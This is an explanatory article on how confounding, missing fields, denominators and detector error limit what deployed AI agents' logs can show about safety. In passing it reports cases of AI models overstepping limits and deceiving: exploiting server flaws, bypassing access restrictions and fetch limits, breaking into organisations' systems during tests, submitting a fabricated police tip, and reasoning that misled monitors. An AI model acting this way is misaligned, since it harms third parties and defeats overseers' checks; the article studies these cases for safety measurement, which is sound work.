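# Confounding in the logs of deployed AI agents: what they can and cannot show about safety

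## What does an agent's log record, and what is confounding?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, edit files, search the web or send email. Companies that run agents keep logs of the inputs an agent received, the actions it proposed and carried out, the approvals people gave, and whatever outcomes the software captured. Developers use these logs to judge how often agents cause harm, whether one model behaves better than another, and whether a safeguard works. A safeguard is anything added to reduce harm, such as human approval or a restricted permission.

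Users picked the task and settings in these logs, software often picked the model, and reviewers allowed some actions and stopped others. None of these choices was made at random, and the reason for a choice often also affects how the session turns out. People watch an agent more closely when the job is dangerous, and dangerous jobs go wrong more often, so comparing watched with unwatched sessions mixes the effect of watching with the effect of danger. Statisticians call this confounding. Hospital records have the same problem, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect how patients fare.

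### What one session leaves in the log

A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent for a user. The user writes a prompt, and the agent answers with text and a series of tool calls, which are single actions it takes through software, such as reading a file, editing it or running tests. The software returns each result to the agent, and eventually the user writes again. Coding agents give the best public view of sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 of them from open-source developers, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. More than 45% of the tool calls are shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system.

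SWE-chat is unusually full. It holds the text of both sides, the results that tools returned, the code that developers finally kept, and for more than 6,600 sessions the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting. A company's monitoring data can be much thinner. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page documents what Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports to a customer's own logging system. With event export switched on and everything else at its default, the customer receives roughly this:

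- for each prompt, its time and length, with the text redacted
- for each request to the model, the model's name, an effort level, token counts (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes), cost and duration
- for each permission decision, the type of tool, "accept" or "reject", and a broad label for where the decision came from
- for each completed tool call, whether it ran without error, how long it took, and the size in bytes of what went in and what came out
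- for each change of permission mode, the old mode, the new one and usually what triggered the switch

Customers can choose to log more, up to complete requests and responses, but even that option redacts the model's extended thinking. Claude Code stores a fuller transcript on the user's machine and deletes it after 30 days by default.

Whether a tool call succeeded is the field that looks most like an outcome, but it has little to do with safety. A command that deletes the wrong directory can run without error. Harm usually shows up outside the log, in a bug report or an angry message a week later, and someone has to connect it to the session.

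Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logs from research systems commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer include the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. They explain that running software exposes the first three anyway, but someone has to build a way to capture the others. Without a record of the reasoning, analysts can only guess at it from what the agent did.

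Labels in a log can also be wrong, so text marked "user" may not be what a person asked for. *RealSWE* (2026) took the first "user" request from each of the 5,851 sessions in an earlier SWE-chat release. More than half of those it reviewed were text from an agent or wrapping that a tool had inserted, and it was left with 718 prompts that users had written.

### Three kinds of claim

*A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2019) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction (answering causal questions). Discussions of agent safety involve all three, often in the same sentence.

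The claim "Agents took a harmful action in 3 of every 1,000 sessions last month" is descriptive. Supporting it requires a definition of harm, a way to detect it and an accurate count of sessions. "A session that looks like this one has a 5% chance of ending badly" is predictive, and it holds only while the patterns behind it persist. "Requiring approval would halve the harm" is causal. It compares the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred if approval had been required, and a log records only what occurred.

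A good predictor can be useless or even harmful as a guide to action. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, an earlier hospital stay predicts death among heart-failure patients, but this does not mean that hospitals should stop admitting them.

In SWE-chat, 65.0% of the agent's output survived into the final version in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer and agent shared the writing. These figures describe the developers in the dataset, who opted in to public logging. But Baumann and colleagues call the gap hard to interpret causally, since the agent's work in the first group may have been closer to what users wanted, or users may have checked it less. If they checked it less, the higher survival rate is not a good reason for a manager to give agents more work.

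An analyst can test a prediction against sessions held back from the analysis, but can't test a causal estimate this way. Hernán and colleagues point out that no metric computed from the data can establish a causal estimate's accuracy, even with perfect measurement. The analyst has to support the estimate with knowledge of how people and software made the choices.

### Potential outcomes, policies and propensities

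The standard way to make a causal question exact is to define a potential outcome for each choice that could be made in a session. If Y is the outcome, say 1 for harm and 0 for none, then Y(manual) is the outcome if a person had to approve each action in the session, and Y(automatic) is the outcome if software approved them. The log records only the outcome for the choice that was made. The effect of the choice is the difference between Y(manual) and Y(automatic), averaged over sessions.

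*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies this to routers, programs that decide which of several models answers a query. Suppose a router sends harder queries to a larger model. Harder queries fail more often whichever model gets them, so someone who compares the models' average results in the log may wrongly conclude that the larger model is worse. The right comparison is between the average result if every query had gone to the larger model and the average if every query had gone to the smaller one.

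Query difficulty is the confounder in this example, a cause that affects both the action taken and the outcome. The router follows a policy, a rule for picking an action from the information available, possibly with some randomness. The policy in force when the log was made is called the logging policy. The probability that it took a given action in a given situation is that action's propensity. If the router sends nine in ten hard queries to the larger model, then sending a hard query to that model has a propensity of 0.9.

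Causal notation distinguishes observing an action from setting it. P(Y | X, A) is the probability of outcome Y among sessions where the context was X and someone chose action A. P(Y | X, do(A)) is the probability of Y in context X if we intervene and set the action to A, whatever anyone would have chosen. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that the two differ when the past decision-maker saw and acted on a further fact U, U also affects the outcome, and the log records only X, A and Y. Knowing that someone chose A then tells us something about U that we would not learn if A were forced.

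What would have to be true for a log to answer the causal question all the same? Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, spell out the usual assumptions for routers, whose logs show only the result of the model that ran:

- Among queries with the same recorded context, the choice of model is independent of the potential outcomes. (This is called ignorability, or unconfoundedness.)
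- Every model had some chance of receiving each kind of query. (This is support, or overlap.)
- The result for one query does not depend on which models handled the others.

The data can help us check overlap, but mostly not ignorability, because ignorability concerns things the log doesn't record. Identification means showing that the data determine the answer under stated assumptions, and it comes before any question of sample size. Frauen and colleagues illustrate this with an automated judge that favours long answers. If its scores are the only outcome recorded, scoring more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

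### An invented example: manual and automatic approval

Suppose a company has logged 2,000 sessions of one agent. A person approved each action in half of the sessions, and software did in the other half. Some sessions ran in production, on live systems that customers depend on, and others ran in a sandbox, an isolated copy of those systems where mistakes do little harm.

| | Manual approval | Automatic approval |
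|---|---|---|
| Production | 40 harmful of 800 (5.0%) | 16 harmful of 200 (8.0%) |
| Sandbox | 1 harmful of 200 (0.5%) | 8 harmful of 800 (1.0%) |
| All sessions | 41 harmful of 1,000 (4.1%) | 24 harmful of 1,000 (2.4%) |
| Same half-and-half mix for both | 2.75% | 4.5% |

Automatic approval looks safer in the third row, but manual approval looks safer in each of the first two. This reversal happens because users chose manual approval for 80% of production sessions and 20% of sandbox sessions, so the manual column consists mostly of dangerous work.

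The last row corrects for this by applying the same mix of tasks to both modes. The whole log is half production and half sandbox, so each mode's two rates get equal weight, which gives 2.75% for manual (0.5 × 5.0% + 0.5 × 0.5%) and 4.5% for automatic (0.5 × 8.0% + 0.5 × 1.0%). Inverse propensity weighting, which weights each session by the inverse of the propensity of the choice made in it, gives the same two figures. If task type is the only confounder, these are the harm rates the company would have seen with everyone on manual or everyone on automatic.

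The effect of abolishing manual approval depends on the sessions that now have it, four-fifths of which are production. Under automatic approval, their rate would rise from 4.1% to 0.8 × 8.0% + 0.2 × 1.0% = 6.6%. Extending manual approval to the sessions that now run automatically would lower their rate from 2.4% to 1.4%. The raw figures can still be used for prediction. Someone who knows only that a session ran on automatic should estimate its risk at 2.4%, provided users go on choosing as they did. That estimate fails once the company makes automatic the setting for everybody, because the setting no longer helps indicate what kind of task the session involves.

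This correction is possible only if the log records whether each job ran in production or in a sandbox. Without that field, the analyst has only the 4.1% and 2.4%, and nothing in the data shows that the comparison is misleading. As Hernán and colleagues observe, an algorithm that ignores causal structure does not flag a variable that is missing from the data. The field might also be too coarse. If users keep manual approval for the riskiest production jobs, such as changes to a customer database, then the 5.0% comes from riskier work than the 8.0%, and manual approval is better than the corrected figures suggest.

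An analyst can also adjust for a variable that should be left alone. Suppose the four cells are the same, but users pick the approval mode for reasons unrelated to risk, and the product then puts most automatic sessions in a sandbox because they are automatic. Sandboxing is now part of what automatic approval does. The raw comparison, 4.1% against 2.4%, therefore gives the full effect of switching, and comparing within task type removes what made automatic approval safer. The same numbers now lead to the opposite advice. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Hernán and colleagues trace it to a failure to see that the right analysis depends on the causal structure.

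A similar problem arises in medical studies of birthweight. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked in pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. Smoking lowers birthweight, so an analyst who adjusts for birthweight can wrongly conclude that smoking protects small babies.

### Who decides, and what the log keeps of it

To tell which story holds, one has to know how each choice came about. Four decisions shape most sessions.

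| Decision | Made by | On what information | Usually in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and permission mode | The user | How risky, hard or familiar the job looks | The choice, seldom the reason |
| Routing to another model | The provider's software | The request, system load, safety checks | The model that answered |
| Approval of an action | A person, a rule or an automatic check | The proposed action and what the reviewer knows about the system | The verdict and a broad source |
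| The next action | The agent, by random sampling | Everything in its current input | The action, and the input only in part |

*The user.* Claude Code's export can show that a user pressed a key combination to switch permission modes, but not whether they were tired of permission prompts or had just finished the dangerous part of the job. Users' choices also depend partly on their own traits, such as expertise. The largest public study of these traits, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. One prompt led to about five agent actions in a typical novice session and twelve in a typical expert session. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, against 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher.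 A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user's goal was met and found hard evidence for it, such as passing tests.

So expertise is associated with both longer runs of unsupervised action and better results. Suppose someone used these sessions to test whether agents do better when left alone for longer. Long runs come disproportionately from experts, who succeed more often for other reasons, so long runs would have a higher success rate even if their length made no difference. The log has no field for expertise, so Anthropic had to infer it from transcripts. A customer whose export redacts the prompts could not make that inference.

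The association between expertise and success looks solid, but the claim that expertise causes the success, while plausible, is much less secure. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, from people in the same broad occupation group, and says this only partly addresses the worry that experts differ in other ways. The expertise rating is also based on the whole transcript, including whether the user tends to correct Claude or the other way round, so events midway through a session can change both the rating and the result, in a direction that is hard to predict. The success label comes from the same transcript, and Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work afterwards.

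Routers differ in how well an outsider can reconstruct the reasons for their choices. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a feature that picks a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available. An analyst who has the request can try to reconstruct its complexity, but Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough to remove the confounding. Availability is less worrying because it has little to do with how well a request would have gone, unless a busy system also gives worse answers.

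Safety routing makes models especially hard to compare from their logs, because a request's apparent risk determines which model handles it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when an automated classifier detects a safeguarded biology task, the system sends the request from Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Opus 5's log therefore accumulates requests that the classifier has already flagged, which would make Opus 5 look worse in a raw comparison of the two models' logs. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that such checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web results, and that the company is also incorporating account trust signals into its safeguards. Customers can't see those signals. When the server has already retried a refused request on another model, the refusal event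 in Claude Code's export flags the retry but omits the refusal's category.

A router's propensities can also change over time. OpenAI launched a router with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router chose a model by conversation type, complexity, need for tools and stated intent, and OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models by hand. The same query could therefore have had different propensities in August and October. OpenAI rolled the router back about four months after launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A log that spans the whole period thus mixes several logging policies.

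A reviewer who approves a command often knows things that the session doesn't record, such as that this server is the live one or that a colleague is halfway through a migration. The log contains the verdict but not this knowledge. The source of the verdict is also unclear. In Anthropic's export, the label "config" covers personal rules, company policy, the current permission mode, permission the user gave earlier in the session, and tools that count as inherently safe, without indicating which applied. It also covers permission requests that failed for technical reasons. Before one software update, the export counted these failures as rejections by the user, so a chart of rejections could drop at the update even if nobody's behaviour changed.

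A second difficulty is that rejected actions produce no result event, because the tool never ran. The log therefore cannot record what a rejected command would have done (its potential outcome), and these are the cases in which the reviewer may have prevented harm.

### When an agent's own choice is unconfounded

The agent makes most of the detailed choices in a session. In the Claude Code study, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In principle, one can store everything that went into the agent's choices, which is not possible for a human's choices.

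A language model takes an input and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the step. Settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, alter the probabilities in a known way. A tool call is a string of tokens, so its propensity is the product of their probabilities. If the three tokens of a short command had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model had a 36% chance of writing exactly that command at that point.

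Suppose the log records the model's whole input (system instructions, conversation and tool results) and the sampling settings. Given these, any remaining variation in the model's action is random. Whether the database is live or the user is careless can affect the action only through the input, which is logged. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point, using a streaming recommendation service, that unconfoundedness holds by construction when the designer randomises actions by a known policy. For an agent, this guarantee covers the action at a given step, but not the user's choice of permission mode or the router's choice of model, which are made outside the model's input. Computing the propensity (the probability of the action given the input) requires either the model itself or token probabilities saved at the time, which the provider may have but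 a customer usually lacks.

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they act. If the log keeps this reasoning, it counts as part of the input to the action. If the log redacts it, an analyst has to average over all the reasoning the model might have written, in practice by running the same input many times. Redacted reasoning that stays in the agent's working context also affects later steps, so it is an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome. This would happen, for example, if the model's reasoning treated the session as a test.

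Long sessions break the guarantee in another way. When a conversation outgrows what the model can take in at once, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Every later action depends on that summary. Claude Code's compaction event records details such as duration and the approximate number of tokens before and after, but not the summary's text. If the summary dropped a user's warning to keep away from a certain folder, an analyst working from the original conversation would compute propensities as if the agent could still see the warning.

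Redaction causes a similar problem, and partial redaction is easy to miss. Even when a customer turns on logging of tool arguments, Claude Code cuts off individual values at 512 characters, so the log may contain only the first few lines of a long script.

A log may also omit the state of the environment, meaning the files, databases and web pages the agent worked on. For example, it may record that the agent read a configuration file and received 4,000 bytes, but not the file's contents. Rebuilding the input requires the file as it was at that moment, but someone has probably edited it by the time anyone investigates. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists checkpoints, rollback targets, human approvals and records of state changes among the fields that an agent trace needs for replay and recovery. The outcome of an action also depends on the state of the environment. A delete command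 that removes scrap files in one directory could destroy the only copy of a customer's data in another, and a reviewer who could see which directory it was had information that is missing from the log.

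## How often do deployed agents cause harm, and can a log tell us?

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by a stated unit of exposure, such as tool calls, sessions or users. Using one to describe how often harm occurs requires a stated population and unit, a complete count of harmful events and correct labels, all of which are harder to get right than they sound. It doesn't require assumptions about why users, routers or reviewers chose as they did, but confounding becomes a problem when someone compares two rates.

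### What a single case establishes

The easiest claim to support from a log is that something happened at least once, since one genuine record is enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

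One of the forms belonged to a police force. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a model running a test on randomly selected websites submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was dated 18 July and went to spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. A harm rate for July calculated in August would not have included this incident.

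Readers can't calculate a rate from these cases. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The cases also come from tests and internal use, so even complete figures would not describe the agents that customers run.

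Counting every harm is difficult even for a company that holds every transcript. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The result is good evidence that break-ins over the internet were rare in those transcripts, but the search could detect only harms that left the signs used in the initial scan.

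Sometimes a whole stream of traffic goes unrecorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, a setting on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on those platforms. These were chats, not agent sessions, but the same fault in an agent's monitoring would leave a log with no flags, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from the log of an agent that had caused no harm.

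Even in a well-documented case, it is much easier to establish what an agent did than why. Anthropic first reported that the models in the break-ins had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which matched the models' written reasoning. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. Its account of the models' actions did not need the same correction.

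### Incident registries have no denominator

Registries collect cases like these from many organisations. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is larger and broader, with 487 records of agent-related events drawn from security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. It classifies 184 of these (38%) as realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence.

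The 38% depends almost entirely on how the cases were discovered, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are.

| How the case came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Researchers usually find and report flaws without harming anyone, while journalists seldom cover near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a database. If researchers published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, and harm stayed as rare among them, the share of registry entries involving harm would fall from 38% to 24% even if agents behaved the same. Kumar and colleagues say the registry cannot support estimates of failure rates because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

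Among the registry's records of generative systems in which the agent itself acted, realised harm appears in 8% of those for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of autonomy. The approval group contains only two records from the wild or from safety failures, against 33 in the fully autonomous group, so the percentages largely reflect different kinds of disclosure.

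Registries must also decide what counts as one case. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record however many victims it had. One entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic now counts four incidents in seven runs, because it treats one model's attacks on the same target in four runs as a single incident. Registries can also repeat errors from news stories. The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected by the October cases, but Anthropic reports only that it briefed the White House.

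### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

Estimating a rate takes a sample of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, is based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which customers' own software uses Claude. Claude read each call together with the instructions and conversation that preceded it, and classified it. The main results were these:

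- 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer
- nearly half were for software engineering

The 0.8% figure is the closest of these to a harm rate, but it is still not a good estimate of one, because most emails to customers do no harm and many harmful actions, such as a bad edit to a file, can be undone. Claude also scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, but Anthropic treats these scores as relative, not absolute. In the riskiest group of calls Anthropic describes, which averaged 6.0, agents were building hidden routes for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests, but it cannot tell tests from real use in this data, so the sample mixes the two in unknown proportions.

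The labels tend to overstate human involvement. When Anthropic checked them, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when there was none. A conversation can contain text from a person, such as a message that the agent is moderating, without anyone steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer may have staff who review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them, so the 73% is best read as an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the calls themselves. Anthropic's researchers validated the labels against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

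Sampling by tool call also gives long sessions more weight. Suppose 100 coding sessions make 100 calls each, and one session in ten includes a single irreversible action. Another 100 sessions handle customer email, make 5 calls each, and always end by sending one message, which is also irreversible. Of the 10,500 calls, 110 are irreversible, or about 1%. Of the 200 sessions, 110 contain an irreversible action, or 55%. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample reflects the volume of agent activity and not necessarily the distribution of uses.

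### Calls, sessions and runs

Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so its study gives no per-session figure for irreversible actions. The per-call figure, 0.8%, doesn't narrow down the share of sessions with an irreversible action very much. If every session had 100 calls, the average would be 0.8 irreversible actions per session. These could all be in 0.8% of sessions, with every call in them irreversible, or 80% of sessions could have exactly one.

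If each call has the same independent chance r of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful call in a session of k calls is 1 − (1 − r)^k. SWE-chat's coding sessions averaged about 110 tool calls. In a session of that length, even a 0.1% rate per call gives a 10% chance of at least one harmful call. Real harms cluster in certain sessions, so the same rate per call would affect a smaller share of sessions.

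A safeguard that limits the rate of harmful steps may not limit the share of sessions with harm. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) study gates, programs that score each action an agent proposes and stop the agent if the score is too high. They prove that a gate can keep the harmful-step rate under any chosen limit while the share of sessions with harm stays well above that limit. For example, if half of all sessions run for 100 steps and do something harmful only at the last one, harmful steps never exceed 1% of the steps in any session, but half of the sessions end in harm.

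They then replayed 984 logged sessions from each of two small open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results may contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. A gate calibrated on harmful steps kept the rate of harmful steps within the limit. But in three of the four settings shown, the share of sessions with harm was the same as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%).

Labelling actions one at a time can also miss harm that results from several actions together. In an example from the same paper, an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note, and later emails the note outside the organisation. Reading and copying are harmless in themselves, and the email looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know where the note came from. In a log that doesn't link the calls, all three actions might be labelled harmless.

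Some published monitoring rates are per completion, which is a single response from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds of completions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in Anthropic's automated monitoring, the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. If the first rate were just under 0.01% and the events were spread evenly, about 3% of sessions with 300 completions would include at least one. The figures are therefore much less reassuring about a long unattended job than about a typical response.

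Other developers' figures may use a different denominator. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, says that only a small share of its agents' actions needs review by its safety classifier, because sandboxes and lists of pre-approved commands already cover many of them. If 5% of actions reached such a classifier and it blocked 4% of those, it would block 0.2% of all actions. Comparing the 4%, rather than the 0.2%, with another company's rate per tool call would overstate the blocking rate twentyfold.

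The choice of population can matter as much as the choice of unit. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) for its Mythos 5 model. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reported 10 of 122 runs (8%) for all the models tested. Both figures are correct, but the 8% is a poor guide to any of the models because it combines the Mythos 5 runs with 79 others, in which the problem occurred once. Neither figure is a rate for deployed agents, because the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards that ship with generally released models.

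Different readers need different measures. A user about to start a session needs to know the risk per session, while a company deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know the number of flags per day. The public may care most about total harm. If harm per session falls by 30% while the number of sessions doubles, total harm rises by 40%.

### Averages can move when nobody changes

Anthropic's study also reports trends, most of them from Claude Code, where the company can link requests into sessions. New users (fewer than 50 sessions) let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely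 need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Growing trust is a plausible explanation for the rise in auto-approval, but the curve could look the same if no user ever changed. Suppose cautious users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and relaxed users auto-approve 60%. If 80% of newcomers are cautious, the average for newcomers is 20%. If relaxed users also use the product most, they might make up 60% of those who reach 750 sessions, and the average there would be 40%. This is realistic because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day or more. Following the same people from their first session onwards would show how much of the rise comes from growing trust.

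Growth in the user base also changes the overall rate. If the rate is 20% for new users and 40% for experienced users, and each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall rate is 30%. If more new users then arrive and double the total number of sessions, new users account for three-quarters of sessions and the overall rate drops to 25%, although neither group has changed its habits. A company that looked only at the overall rate might conclude that its users had become more careful.

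Claude Code's longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that a larger and more varied group of users may have contributed to the decline, along with a return from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

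The remaining trends could also reflect differences in who used the agents and for what. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence anyway. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models, more practised staff and a different mix of tasks could each account for part of the fall in interventions.

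The same applies to harm rates. If novices cause more accidents than experienced users, the rate rises when more novices join, even if the agent is no worse than before. Analysts can guard against this by reporting rates separately by user experience and type of task, or by reweighting each month's data to a fixed mix of users and tasks, as in the earlier example of manual and automatic approval.

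### What a small labelling error does to a rare harm

Few harmful sessions announce themselves, so companies rely on detectors, usually other models, to find them. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is harmful. A detector flags 80% of the harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 sessions, this happens:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
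|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged sessions (7.4%) are harmful. The detector correctly clears 99% of harmless sessions, but there are so many of them that the other 1% produce 999 false flags. As a result, the share of sessions flagged, 1.08%, is nearly eleven times the true harm rate. Any analysis that starts from flagged sessions, such as a comparison of approval modes among them, has the same problem unless someone has checked the flags.

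If the detector's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Write p for the true rate, q for the share flagged, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from harmful sessions that the detector caught and harmless ones that it got wrong:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it for medical screening tests. Here it gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 / 0.79 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

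The correction works well only if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. If the specificity is 99.0% but the analyst assumes 98.9%, the formula gives −0.03%, an impossible result that people would normally round to zero. Assuming 99.1% gives 0.23%, more than double the true rate of 0.10%. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate far less. Assuming 90% instead of the correct 80% lowers it only from 0.10% to 0.09%. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require running the detector on about 38,000 sessions already known to be harmless.

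Checking the flagged sessions takes less work. If people read all 1,079 and confirm that 80 are harmful, this removes the false alarms, so the estimate no longer depends on specificity. Dividing 80 by the detector's sensitivity of 80% gives the full 100 harmful sessions. But measuring sensitivity requires finding the harmful sessions that the detector missed. Only about one in 5,000 unflagged sessions is harmful, so a reviewer who read a random sample of 1,000 would probably find none.

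Similar arithmetic applies to real detectors. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's own benchmarks, the automatic check on Claude Code's actions wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of real overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than it should. If one action in 10,000 were overeager, about 2% of the flags would be correct. That may be acceptable for a safeguard if someone can quickly approve a wrongly flagged action, but it makes the raw number of flags almost useless as a measure of harm.

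The correction also assumes that sensitivity is the same for every kind of harm, which Anthropic's tests of its monitors on the cybersecurity break-ins suggest is false. One set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most, so a sensitivity estimated on ordinary mistakes could be far too high for the most serious harms. A detector can also give different verdicts on the same case. Cursor ran the same case through its classifier repeatedly to look for verdicts that flipped between allow and block, and usually traced them to an underspecified policy or prompt. When harm is defined that loosely, there is no definite true rate for a correction to recover.

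### When the log contains no harm

A company may search its log and find no harm. If the true harm rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of this result in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the largest rate compatible with the data is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the largest compatible rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

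If an agent causes no harm in 1,000 sessions, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 sessions without a harmful event. If its detector catches only 80% of harms, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8 × n), where n is the number of sessions, and the company would need 375,000 sessions with no detected harm.

Repeated sessions from the same source can be much weaker evidence than n independent sessions. The four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company used the same test with the same faulty setup, so they were hardly independent. Similarly, 1,000 clean sessions from ten customers may be weak evidence about an eleventh. If a customer's setup determines whether harm can occur, there are only ten independent observations, and up to about 26% of customers could have a dangerous setup.

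The rule also works only if the future resembles the past. A clean record from months when the agent could only read files can't be used to set a limit on harm once it can delete them.

### Blocked actions and attempted harm

Safeguards that prevent harm by blocking commands also remove evidence, because the log can't show what a blocked command would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would offend while on bail only if a judge grants it.

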